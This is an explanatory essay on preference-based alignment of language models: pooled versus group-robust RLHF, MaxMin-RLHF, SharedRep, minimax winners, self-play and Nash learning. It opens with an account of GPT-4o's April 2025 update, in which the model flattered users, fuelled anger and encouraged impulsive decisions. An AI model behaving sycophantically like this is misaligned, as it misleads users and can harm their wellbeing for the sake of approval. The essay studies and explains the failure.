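On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the 27th and began withdrawing the update on the 28th.

OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added that a single default couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

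Besides the clicks, the update changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, and it didn't publish a version of the model that differed only in the clicks.

The episode also doesn't show that the people who clicked differed from those who didn't. They probably did, since they chose whether to click, but most people may enjoy agreement when they receive it. If so, a representative sample of clicks would have led to the same failure. Someone with a sore back who wants to hear that the gym is fine may well reward blunt encouragement, and is unlikely to change the rating if the pain is worse a week later. Recruiting different people wouldn't fix that, because the problem is what the click measures.

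OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user response. It later said this was "the wrong call" and that concerns about behaviour could block future releases even when user tests looked good.

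One warning sign is that approval rises while careful reviewers become less happy with the answers. A more direct check is to ask the assistant the same question twice, stating opposite opinions, and see whether it agrees both times.

### Prolific, careless and strategic raters

A panel that matches the users can still give the wrong result if some members contribute far more comparisons than others. Suppose the back-pain panel has eight people from group 1 and two from group 2, in the same proportions as the users, but each person in group 2 gives ten times as many comparisons as each person in group 1. Group 2 then supplies 71% of the data. With κ = 5, the balanced explanation (B) beats blunt advice (A) in 73% of comparisons, although it would win only 34% if everyone contributed equally.

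Careless raters are common. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of their 400 participants, 158 of them for failing at least one of two attention checks, and describe this rate as normal for such work. Random clicking pulls results towards an even split, so if the excluded people had clicked at random and stayed in the data, the 52.4% preference would have shrunk to about 51.3%.

Consistent shortcuts are worse than random errors because they don't cancel out. A tired rater who always picks the longer or more polished answer trains the reward model to score such answers higher. Strict attention checks may also do harm by removing more people from some groups than from others, for instance people who read English more slowly.

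Strategic raters understand the task and misreport on purpose. They might be activists who want the assistant to favour their cause, or companies that want better answers about their products. Exaggerating a real preference can also be strategic, as when Borda voting gives raters an incentive to misreport. In the example, A wins 66% of comparisons against B, and a coordinated group would need to supply about a quarter of all comparisons to erase that lead. This is difficult across a whole dataset but may be easy on one topic. If only 40 comparisons concern back pain, 13 extra votes for B are enough.

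All three problems show up as a result that depends on very few people. If removing one rater or a small cluster of accounts reverses which answer wins, the data doesn't support a claim about what users want. This check can't tell a strategic rater from a sincere one with unusual tastes, and the studies above didn't test for strategic behaviour.

### When a small expert panel does better

Some developers would reply that a few well-chosen experts are better than a large representative sample, and for questions with a correct answer they are often right. If a misconception is so common that each member of the public has only a 40% chance of choosing the correct answer, a majority of 11 people picked at random will be right 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. Enlarging the panel makes it less accurate, and one specialist who is right 90% of the time is far more useful than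 either panel.

Some harms also take specialist knowledge to recognize. A person with back pain, numbness around the groin and trouble urinating needs emergency care, and a doctor is much more likely than a typical user to notice that a reassuring answer is dangerous. Few people can judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone build a weapon.

The GPT-4o episode gives this argument modest support. OpenAI's testers noticed something that its user tests had missed, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. They were also OpenAI's own model designers. Their expertise in applying the company's published rules qualified them to spot departures from those rules, but not to decide for users what the rules should be.

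Expertise helps much less with questions of value. A doctor can estimate the risk that exercise will make an injury worse, but it is up to the patient how much risk is worth taking to stay fit. Doctors as a group may also prefer caution and referral for professional reasons that patients don't share. If a developer asks doctors to choose between complete answers, their choices will mix medical knowledge with any preference for caution. The developer can separate the two by asking doctors only whether each answer is accurate and safe, and asking users which of the acceptable answers they prefer.

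People can disagree about which of the two kinds a question belongs to. Men and women in Ali and colleagues' study applied the same written definition of toxicity differently, even though whether an answer is toxic sounds like something a trained reviewer could settle. Ali and colleagues argue that including more perspectives makes models safer as well as fairer, citing their finding that keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than a majority vote did. This is a good reason to preserve disagreement within a panel, but the experiment didn't compare members of the public with experts.

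## Training for the group that is served worst

Worst-group training maximises the utility of whichever group fares worst. With the KL penalty included, the objective is

max over π of [min over groups g of U_g(π)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Chakraborty and colleagues take the egalitarian rule behind this objective from Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. The rule is about individuals, but they apply it to groups. Because U_g is an average over a group's members, someone with unusual tastes in a well-served group can still fare worse than anyone in the worst-served group.

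### The best compromise in the running example

This example ignores the KL penalty for now. Blunt advice (A) is worth 0 to group 2 and a referral (C) is worth only 0.1 to group 1, so the best single answer is the balanced explanation (B), which is worth 0.7 to group 1 and 0.6 to group 2. The policy can raise group 2's score by sometimes giving C. If it gives C with probability c and B otherwise, group 1 gets 0.7 − 0.6c and group 2 gets 0.6 + 0.4c. The two are equal at c = 0.1, so the solution gives B 90% of the time and C 10%, and each group gets 0.64.

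No policy can do better. In a weighted average that counts group 1's utility at 0.4 and group 2's at 0.6, A scores 0.40 and B and C both score 0.64, so no mixture of answers exceeds 0.64. The worse-off group's utility can't be higher than this average, so it can't exceed 0.64 either. In effect, the objective gives group 2 a weight of 60%, although group 2 makes up 20% of users.

The average over all users falls from 0.80 under A to 0.64. Each person in group 2 gains 0.64 and each person in group 1 loses only 0.36, but group 1 is four times as large.

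The KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. With β = 0.2, the best policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31, and each group gets a utility of about 0.58. This policy is 0.15 nats from the reference policy, compared with 0.92 for the solution without a penalty. Pooled training with the same β gave group 1 a utility of 0.87 and group 2 only 0.21.

### MaxMin-RLHF

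Chakraborty and colleagues' method sorts raters into groups, fits one reward model per group, and then trains a single policy. If the developer doesn't know the groups, the method finds them by expectation-maximisation (EM). The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. EM then alternates between guessing which group each rater belongs to and refitting the reward models to those guesses.

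1. Assign. For each rater, calculate the probability that each reward model gives to all of that rater's choices. Put the rater in the group whose model gives the highest probability.
2. Refit. Train each reward model on the comparisons from the raters in its group.
3. Repeat until the groups settle.

Suppose the two models already match groups 1 and 2 with κ = 5, and a rater has preferred B to A twice and C to B once. Group 1's model gives these choices a probability of 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.0016, and group 2's gives them 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.80, so the rater joins group 2. A single comparison is much weaker evidence. A rater who has made only one comparison, preferring B to A, also joins group 2 but has a 43% chance of belonging to group 1, because group 1 is so much larger. Chidambaram and colleagues use a softer version of EM, which gives each rater a probability of belonging to each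 group and accounts for the groups' sizes.

If each rater makes only one comparison between two answers, no method can reliably recover the groups. When half the raters have tastes exactly opposite to the other half's, every pair of answers splits 50:50, whatever those tastes are. Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking each rater to pick the best of three answers makes the groups recoverable in theory, provided that rewards are linear in known features and the answers vary enough. They simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each user. Models trained on three-way choices predicted the preferences of the two opposed personalities with 58% accuracy, versus 51.5% and 55% for two-way choices. With plenty of data and the true groups known, accuracy was 76% and 77%, so three-way choices closed only a small part of the gap.

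Once MaxMin-RLHF has its reward models, it repeatedly estimates each group's average score under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and makes one PPO update to raise that group's score, with the usual KL penalty. In the example, the reference policy serves group 2 worst, so the first updates favour C and B over A. When group 1's score becomes the lower one, the updates switch to its reward model. Without a KL penalty, the policy would settle near the 90:10 mixture, with roughly 60% of updates going to group 2.

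The first test used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This case is easy because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so one review could please everybody. In the back-pain example, no answer does.

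The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. It had three pairs of groups with different preferences. For each pair, EM started with 60 users, half from each group, and sorted all of them correctly by the fourth round. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates, in percent, for group A and group B in each pair.

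| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, groups equal in size | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, group A ten times larger | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

When group B was a small minority, a single reward model left it worse off than no preference training did. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over the last row is hard to interpret because its reward models seem to have come from the evenly split users. Its gains over the middle row, which is a fairer comparison, range from about 1 to 8 points. A win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of these gains is convincing alone, although all six are positive.

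### Group robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO. (They shorten the name to GRPO, but the method is unrelated to group relative policy optimization.) They minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over π of [max over groups g of L_DPO(π, D_g)],

where D_g is the set of comparisons from group g.

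Instead of switching abruptly to the worst group, the algorithm keeps a weight α_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Write s_g for the group's share of the data and η for a step size. Each training step does the following:

1. Draw one comparison at random. It comes from group g with probability s_g.
2. Multiply α_g by exp(η × loss / s_g), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
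3. Update the policy on this comparison, with the size of the update multiplied by α_g / s_g.

Dividing by s_g cancels the advantage a large group would get from being drawn more often. Suppose group 1 supplies 80% of the data and has a loss of 0.4, while group 2 supplies 20% and has a loss of 0.9. If both weights start at 0.5, η is 0.01 and the losses stay constant, group 2's weight rises to about 0.62 after 100 steps. For simple models in which only the last layer changes, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the average policy across all steps approaches the lowest possible value.

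The method also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer each group differently, but it also needs that name when it serves users. This makes the method more a way to learn every group's wishes about equally well than a search for a compromise.

The main experiment fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The robust version gave extra weight to the two groups whose answers the model predicted worst at the start. Compared with the same training without group weights, it lowered the highest group loss and raised the lowest group accuracy. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two groups were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five. In that case, the worst-served group is not always the smallest. Simulations with two groups support this. When the groups differed only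 in size, reweighting them by size worked almost as well as the robust method. When they were equal in size but had different preferences, reweighting had no effect, but the robust method still helped.

The survey experiment treated the most popular answer in each country as that country's preference, so a model can do well on this test and still ignore every minority within a country.

### Comparing utilities between groups

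To find the worst-off group, a developer has to establish that 0.38 for one group is less than 0.73 for another. Comparisons can't show this, because each rater compares answers only with other answers, and no comparison sets one group's satisfaction against another's. Adding 0.3 to all of group 2's utilities would not change a single choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) raises the same problem for reward models that cover several domains. If no rater ever compares an answer in one domain with an answer in another, nothing in the data connects the two sets of scores.

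The unknown constant can affect which answers people get under the worst-group objective, but it doesn't matter when the objective is average utility, since adding 0.3 to group 2's utilities raises every policy's average by 0.06. This is an argument for averaging, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes as a natural choice when one policy has to serve several types of user.

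The table shows how two changes in measuring group 2's utilities affect the best policy in the running example, again without a KL penalty. Neither change alters anyone's ranking of the answers. The last column is for minimax regret, an alternative objective explained below.

| Group 2's utilities | Worst-group policy | Minimax-regret policy |
|---|---|---|
| As given (0, 0.6, 1.0) | B 0.9, C 0.1 | B 0.9, C 0.1 |
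| Halved (0, 0.3, 0.5) | B 0.5, C 0.5 | A 0.17, B 0.83 |
| Raised by 0.3 (0.3, 0.9, 1.3) | A 0.22, B 0.78 | B 0.9, C 0.1 |

Halving group 2's utilities makes the group look worse off, so the policy gives C half the time and each group gets a utility of 0.4. Raising them makes group 2 look well off, so the policy stops giving C and some users get blunt advice instead.

A halving like this can easily happen by accident. A fitted reward is utility multiplied by the choice sharpness κ, plus an unknown constant. If group 2's raters choose half as sharply as group 1's and the constant stays the same, their rewards are half as large. The objective would then favour group 2 because its raters were careless, and a group could gain by answering carelessly on purpose.

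Real reward models also score some kinds of material higher than others. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) reports that a standard reward model gave much higher average scores to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH data than to the harmlessness part. That gap doesn't show that the harmlessness answers served people worse.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge in *SharedRep-RLHF* that comparisons determine a group's reward only up to a constant. They make groups comparable by assuming that every reward is a linear function of the same known features. This assumption determines which group is worst off, but the answer may not be meaningful, because shifting all the feature vectors by the same amount would leave every comparison unchanged while changing each group's score by a different amount.

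*Minimax regret* avoids the problem of the constant. A group's regret is the utility it would get from a policy trained for it alone, minus the utility it gets from the shared policy:

R_g(π) = U_g(π*_g) − U_g(π).

The minimax-regret objective makes the largest regret as small as possible. Any constant added to a group's utilities appears in both terms of that group's regret and cancels. Rescaling the utilities still changes the policy, but in the opposite direction from the worst-group objective. When group 2's utilities are halved, group 2 has less to lose, so the minimax-regret policy moves towards A, while the worst-group policy moves towards C.

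Chidambaram and colleagues use this objective to combine the policies they train for each group. They repeatedly measure each group's regret, give more weight to groups with higher regret, and continue DPO on the reweighted comparisons. In a test with simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, the largest regret for any group was 1.73 with this method, compared with 3.18 for pooled DPO and 3.54 for choosing at random among the four groups' policies. All the remaining regret fell on the Mexican users, who supplied 30% of the data, twice as much as the British.

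A developer can also fix the scale by convention. Halpern and colleagues consider utilities that lie between 0 and 1 for every rater. In the example, stretching each group's utilities to fill that range gives B 94% of the time and C 6%. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead normalises each reward against earlier rewards from users with similar preferences. Both conventions treat all groups as having about the same amount at stake, which is reasonable for a vote but wrong if one group hardly cares about the answer. It would be sensible to solve the problem under several conventions, because if the policy changes a lot, the developer's ethical judgement is determining the outcome rather than the data.

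### Adversarial preference distributions

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) extend worst-case training from groups of people to trade-offs between qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They train one model to follow the trade-off the user specifies in the prompt, with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The reward is the sum of the scores for each quality, weighted in those proportions.

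Training such a model means choosing which trade-offs to practise. Earlier methods draw them from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for weights that add up to 1, and keep changing it during training:

1. Draw some trade-offs from the current distribution and let the model answer prompts under them.
2. Shift the distribution towards the trade-offs that earned the least.
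3. Draw new trade-offs from the shifted distribution and train the model on them with PPO.

Training only on the worst trade-off would make the target change abruptly whenever a different trade-off became the worst. Training on a distribution of trade-offs also gives weight to those near the worst one.

Differences of scale are a problem here too, because a quality with larger scores would dominate the choice of what to train on. The second step therefore replaces each raw score with the answer's approximate rank in its batch. The third step still uses the raw scores, so the problem remains there.

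Lee and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B. On the BeaverTails dataset, the trade-off their model served worst did better than the worst-served trade-off under any competing method, for both pairs of qualities tested. Training for harmlessness and helpfulness took 9 GPU-hours, compared with 18.5 for the alternative that needed the least compute and 102 for training a separate model for each of 11 trade-offs. Fixed distributions of trade-offs were unreliable. Of the three tested, the one that concentrated on balanced trade-offs did best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

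This approach suits users who can say what they want. A member of group 2 could ask for more caution and get a referral, and group 1 would be no worse off. The developer still has to choose a trade-off for everyone who doesn't change the setting.

### Small groups and shared features

MaxMin-RLHF was meant to protect minorities, but it works poorly when the minority is small. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the method served the minority nearly as well as the majority only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data.

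The cause is that each group has a separate reward model. The error of a model fitted to N_g comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_g. With 10,000 comparisons in total, a 1% minority supplies 100, so its reward model has about ten times the error of one fitted to the full dataset. For a 20% minority, the error is only about 2.2 times as large. When the minority is the worst-off group, training maximises the reward that the developer has measured least accurately. Because the error depends on the number of comparisons, 20% is not a general threshold. A 1% group in a dataset of a million comparisons would supply 10,000, which could be enough.

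SharedRep-RLHF reduces the error by assuming that groups care about many of the same things. A language model turns each answer into a long list of features, a shared layer condenses these into K traits, and each group has its own weights on the traits:

θ_g = B w_g.

Here θ_g contains the group's reward parameters, B is the shared layer, and w_g is the group's K weights. Everyone's comparisons help train B, so the minority's own data only has to determine a few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues used K = 2 for film reviews and K = 16 for school math problems. In the math test, the majority mostly wanted short answers, the minority mostly wanted answers that teach by asking guiding questions, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score under each method.

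| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

For comparison, policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics. Sharing helped most where the minority was small. In the mathematics test, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, probably because they had enough data by then and the shared layer limited what the models using it could express. Both tests gave the groups a common interest by design, and a minority with nothing in common with the majority would gain less from sharing.

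The theory behind the method is too optimistic, because its bound on each group's error depends on the size of the whole dataset, however small the group. The bound can't be right for a group with no raters, since there would be no data to determine that group's weights. A developer still needs some data from each group.

### Noisy and extreme groups

Because the objective doesn't weight groups by size, one unusual group can determine the result. Suppose the back-pain data includes a third group whose members click at random. Its fitted reward is the same for every answer, say 0.3 once the unknown constant is included. No policy can change that number, so the minimum over groups can never exceed 0.3. The reference policy already gives groups 1 and 2 more than 0.3, so with any KL penalty the best policy is the reference policy, and training helps no one, even if the third group has only a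 few members.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove a lemma that points to the same danger. According to the lemma, the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads its probability most evenly over the answers. The lemma can't hold for every choice of constants, since adding a constant to a group's reward can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy. But raters who choose at random produce flat rewards and spread-out ideal policies, so by this criterion they would often count as the worst off.

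Group robust preference optimisation has a similar weakness because it uses prediction loss to measure how badly a group fares. If a group's choices split 60:40 for reasons the model can't predict, its loss can't fall below 0.67, compared with 0.20 for a group that splits 95:5. The algorithm will keep adding weight to the first group long after the model has learned all it can from that group's data. Asking raters some questions twice, as described earlier, would reveal such a group before training.

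Sincere people with extreme tastes can have as much influence as the random clickers. If people who value a referral at 1.0 and any other answer at 0 replace the random clickers, the best policy gives blunt advice (A) 47% of the time and a referral (C) 53% of the time. It never gives the balanced explanation (B), which most people found acceptable, because the new group values it at 0, the same as blunt advice. Every group then gets 0.53 instead of 0.64. The result is the same if the new group is one user in a thousand.

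A less strict objective limits this influence. Ramesh and colleagues accept that their objective may be too conservative and suggest a parameter that trades worst-group performance against the average. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) study prediction models and minimise overall error while keeping every group's error below a cap. The equivalent in the running example is to maximise average utility while guaranteeing each group some minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the best policy for groups 1 and 2 gives A 17% of the time and B 83%, so the average is 0.70 and group 2 gets 0.5. The developer has to choose the minimum, which depends on the same uncertain scale.

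### People who belong to several groups

Chakraborty et al. and Mukherjee et al. both assume that each rater belongs to exactly one group. But people belong to several groups at once, by age, sex, language and opinion, and protecting groups defined by one trait at a time can miss groups defined by two. Suppose an assistant's users are split equally among young men, young women, older men and older women. Young men and older women get a utility of 0.9, while young women and older men get 0.5. Men, women, young people and older people all average 0.7, so an objective based only on these averages misses the gap.

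Diana and colleagues allow groups to overlap without losing their guarantees. They treat training as a game in which a regulator raises the weight on groups with high error and a learner refits the model to the reweighted data. A young woman's data counts towards women, young people and young women, so the regulator can raise the weight on young women if the error is high for them in particular. But narrower groups have fewer members, and Diana and colleagues show that the size of the smallest group limits how well the results carry over to new people. Adding many narrow groups therefore brings back the problem of poorly measured preferences.

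A developer who can't list the groups can instead train for a range of possible populations. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) train for the worst case among preference distributions that differ somewhat from the one in the data. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues use a lighter version for allocating public-health resources, where preference data is scarce. Neither approach needs group labels, but the developer has to decide how much real users might differ from the raters.

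## Training a model that no rival is preferred to

Minimax over rival policies does not require comparing utilities between groups, because it depends only on how often people choose one answer over another. It also works for preferences that no reward model can represent.

Suppose three groups of equal size judge answers A, B and C to a prompt. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each answer loses to another by two to one. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. No reward function can match these preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A.

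A pooled reward model trained equally on all three pairs gives the answers the same score, because each wins half its comparisons, so training leaves the policy unchanged. With incomplete data, the result is arbitrary. Without comparisons between A and C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly by scoring A 1.39 higher than C, although two-thirds of people prefer C to A. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that leaving out a different pair can make B or C the winner instead.

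It is less clear how often real preferences form cycles. Pásztor and colleagues cite examples from both human and AI judgements, but a population's preferences form a cycle only if its members disagree in a particular way, and the back-pain users don't.

### The minimax winner

The minimax winner is the equilibrium of the game between two policies described earlier. If a player's payoff is their policy's win rate minus one half, the game is zero-sum, because one player gains what the other loses. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy.

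In the cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. Against this mixture, a rival that always gives A ties with A, beats B two-thirds of the time and beats C one-third of the time, so its average win rate is (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2. A rival that always gives B or always gives C also averages 1/2, and so does any mixture of the three answers. A policy that always gives A, however, loses two-thirds of comparisons to one that always gives C.

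A policy that no rival is preferred to always exists when the number of answers is finite and policies may randomise. Suppose two players each choose a policy, and let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the second player can hold the first to v, so the highest win rate the second can guarantee is 1 − v. Both players have the same options, so this must also equal v. Therefore v is one half, and a policy that guarantees v wins at least half the time against any rival.

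When the groups differ in size, the probabilities change. Pásztor and colleagues give the formula for a cycle in which each group has less than half the population. If the groups have shares α₁, α₂ and α₃, the minimax winner gives A with probability 1 − 2α₃, B with 1 − 2α₁ and C with 1 − 2α₂. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the answers get 50%, 20% and 30%. B appears least often even though it is the first choice of 35% of people, because the objective makes the policy hard to beat and doesn't match the probabilities to the groups' shares.

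If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the minimax winner always gives that answer. Adding more answers that lose to it doesn't change this. In the earlier example where 60% of raters put X first, adding a third answer that nobody put first made pooled fitting switch from X to Y. The minimax winner gives X with or without the third answer.

### Self-play preference optimisation

The traditional way to find an equilibrium is to train two policies against each other. This takes twice the memory of training one, and adversarial training is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. Preferences are antisymmetric, meaning that if π beats π′ 60% of the time, π′ beats π 40% of the time. Two players who start with the same policy therefore face the same problem, and if they use the same learning rule, their policies stay identical after every update. The developer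 can therefore train a single policy against itself.

Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), uses an answer's win rate against the current policy as its reward:

r_t(y) = Σ π_t(y′) P(y ≻ y′), summed over the answers y′.

In practice, the policy produces a batch of answers to the same prompt, a judge compares them, and each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats. An answer that beats three of its four competitors gets 0.75. For a single prompt, the idealised update is

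π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η r_t(y)),

where η is a step size. This resembles ordinary policy training with a reward that changes as the policy changes. Swamy and colleagues say that standard methods might approximate it if the developer kept collecting comparisons on the policy's latest answers and updated the reward model often enough.

Suppose the policy for the cycle gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. C has the highest win rate, 53%, because it beats A and A is common. A wins 52% and B 45%. The update shifts probability towards C and A. Once C is common enough, B starts winning, then A again, and the policy keeps cycling. In this example, no update reduces the policy's KL divergence from the target of one third each.

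The average of the policies from all T rounds is an approximate minimax winner, with an error of at most twice the regret per round. Regret is how much worse the learner did over the T rounds than the best fixed policy would have done in hindsight. For suitable learning rules, regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the average policy converges to a minimax winner. The error typically falls like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, the error falls like 1/T.

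Swamy and colleagues tested SPO mostly on continuous control, where the policy moves a simulated robot, and not on language models. They also tested it on a small problem with three options and three groups whose preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while training with a reward model always ended up choosing a single option.

In a harder test, a simulated robot walked around a plane. Each finishing point lost to points in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the point further from the centre won. The robot's finishing points moved in full circles as training went on. Averaged over all of training, the robot's behaviour matched the minimax winner, as the theorem suggests, but a developer who stopped at any one moment would have had a robot that favoured one direction.

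With a true reward and error-free comparisons, SPO learned at least as quickly as the reward-model method. When the researchers flipped some comparisons at random, SPO kept up on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out random mistakes, but this version of SPO had no way to do so. This matters for human feedback because raters also make mistakes.

### Nash learning from human feedback

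*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) brought the same objective to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this prediction doesn't depend on how the developer sampled the pairs, whereas a reward model's scores do. A preference model can also represent a cycle of preferences.

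They add a KL penalty for both players:

max over π of min over π′ of [P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref)].

This game has exactly one equilibrium. To reach it, Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent). Each round has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy, by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities and rescaling.
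2. Measure each answer's win rate against the mixture.
3. Start from the mixture and raise the probability of answers with high win rates.

Pulling the policy back towards a fixed reference policy in every round stops it from cycling. The final policy converges, so the developer needn't store old ones. With a suitable step size, its KL divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8/[β²(T + 1)]. For β = 0.2 that is 200/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats takes about 2,000 rounds. The proof covers a policy stored as a table of probabilities, not a neural network.

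For real language models, the researchers use a policy-gradient version in which the opponent is a mixture of the current model and the original fine-tuned model. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare the summaries. The table shows how often the trained models beat the original model and a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

| Weight of the original model in the opponent | Win rate against the original | Win rate against RLHF |
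|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (only the original) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The model in the last row, trained only to beat the original, does so 94% of the time but still loses badly to RLHF, so a high win rate against one opponent is little evidence of how a model will do against others. The model with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 others in the comparison, but this is weak evidence that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models of preference and the researchers did little tuning. They say the experiment illustrates the method and doesn't establish its superiority.

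Munos, Piot and colleagues extended Nash-MD to multi-turn interactions in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (2024). In a test environment with a known reward, their method did as well as reinforcement learning that used the reward directly.

### Fitting win rates directly

A similarly named method, SPPO, comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. It aims for the same equilibrium as SPO and starts from the same update, but turns each update into a regression problem instead of running a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO. For each sampled answer, the loss is

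(ln[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η[r_t(y) − 1/2])².

An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep the same probability. With η = 1, an answer that wins 70% should become e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as likely. DPO only widens the gap between a winning and a losing answer, which it can do without making the winner more likely.

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds on 60,000 prompts. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. Training used the best and worst of the five. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and adjusts the win rate for the judge's bias toward long answers. The original Mistral model scored 17.1%.

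| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| DPO, repeated each round | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| IPO (a variant of DPO with a squared loss), repeated each round | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |

Another team used repeated DPO with the same starting model and preference model, and their model scored 26.4%. SPPO's advantage over well-tuned DPO may therefore be closer to two points than six. SPPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 22.9% to 38.8%.

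These gains don't show that the models are near an equilibrium. The theorem for SPPO covers the average policy over many rounds, with a step size η that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The experiments used three rounds, η = 1,000 and a single final model. A win rate against GPT-4 Turbo also doesn't show whether a model would win at least half the time against every rival, as a minimax winner must.

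### Reaching the equilibrium with one model

To deploy an average policy, a developer would have to keep every past version of the model and pick one at random for each request. Nash-MD avoids this, but its KL penalty moves the equilibrium. In the three-way cycle, with β = 0.2 and a reference policy that gives A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the equilibrium of the penalised game gives them about 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. A rival that always gives C beats this equilibrium policy in 54% of comparisons.

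*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removes the shift by moving the reference policy. The method trains towards the equilibrium of the penalised game, makes the result the new reference policy, or "magnet", and starts again. Wang and colleagues prove that each new equilibrium is closer to the minimax winner of the original game than the last, and that the sequence converges to it. Within each stage, the error shrinks by a constant factor at every step. Because nobody can tell exactly when a large model has reached an equilibrium, the practical version replaces the reference policy after a fixed number of steps.

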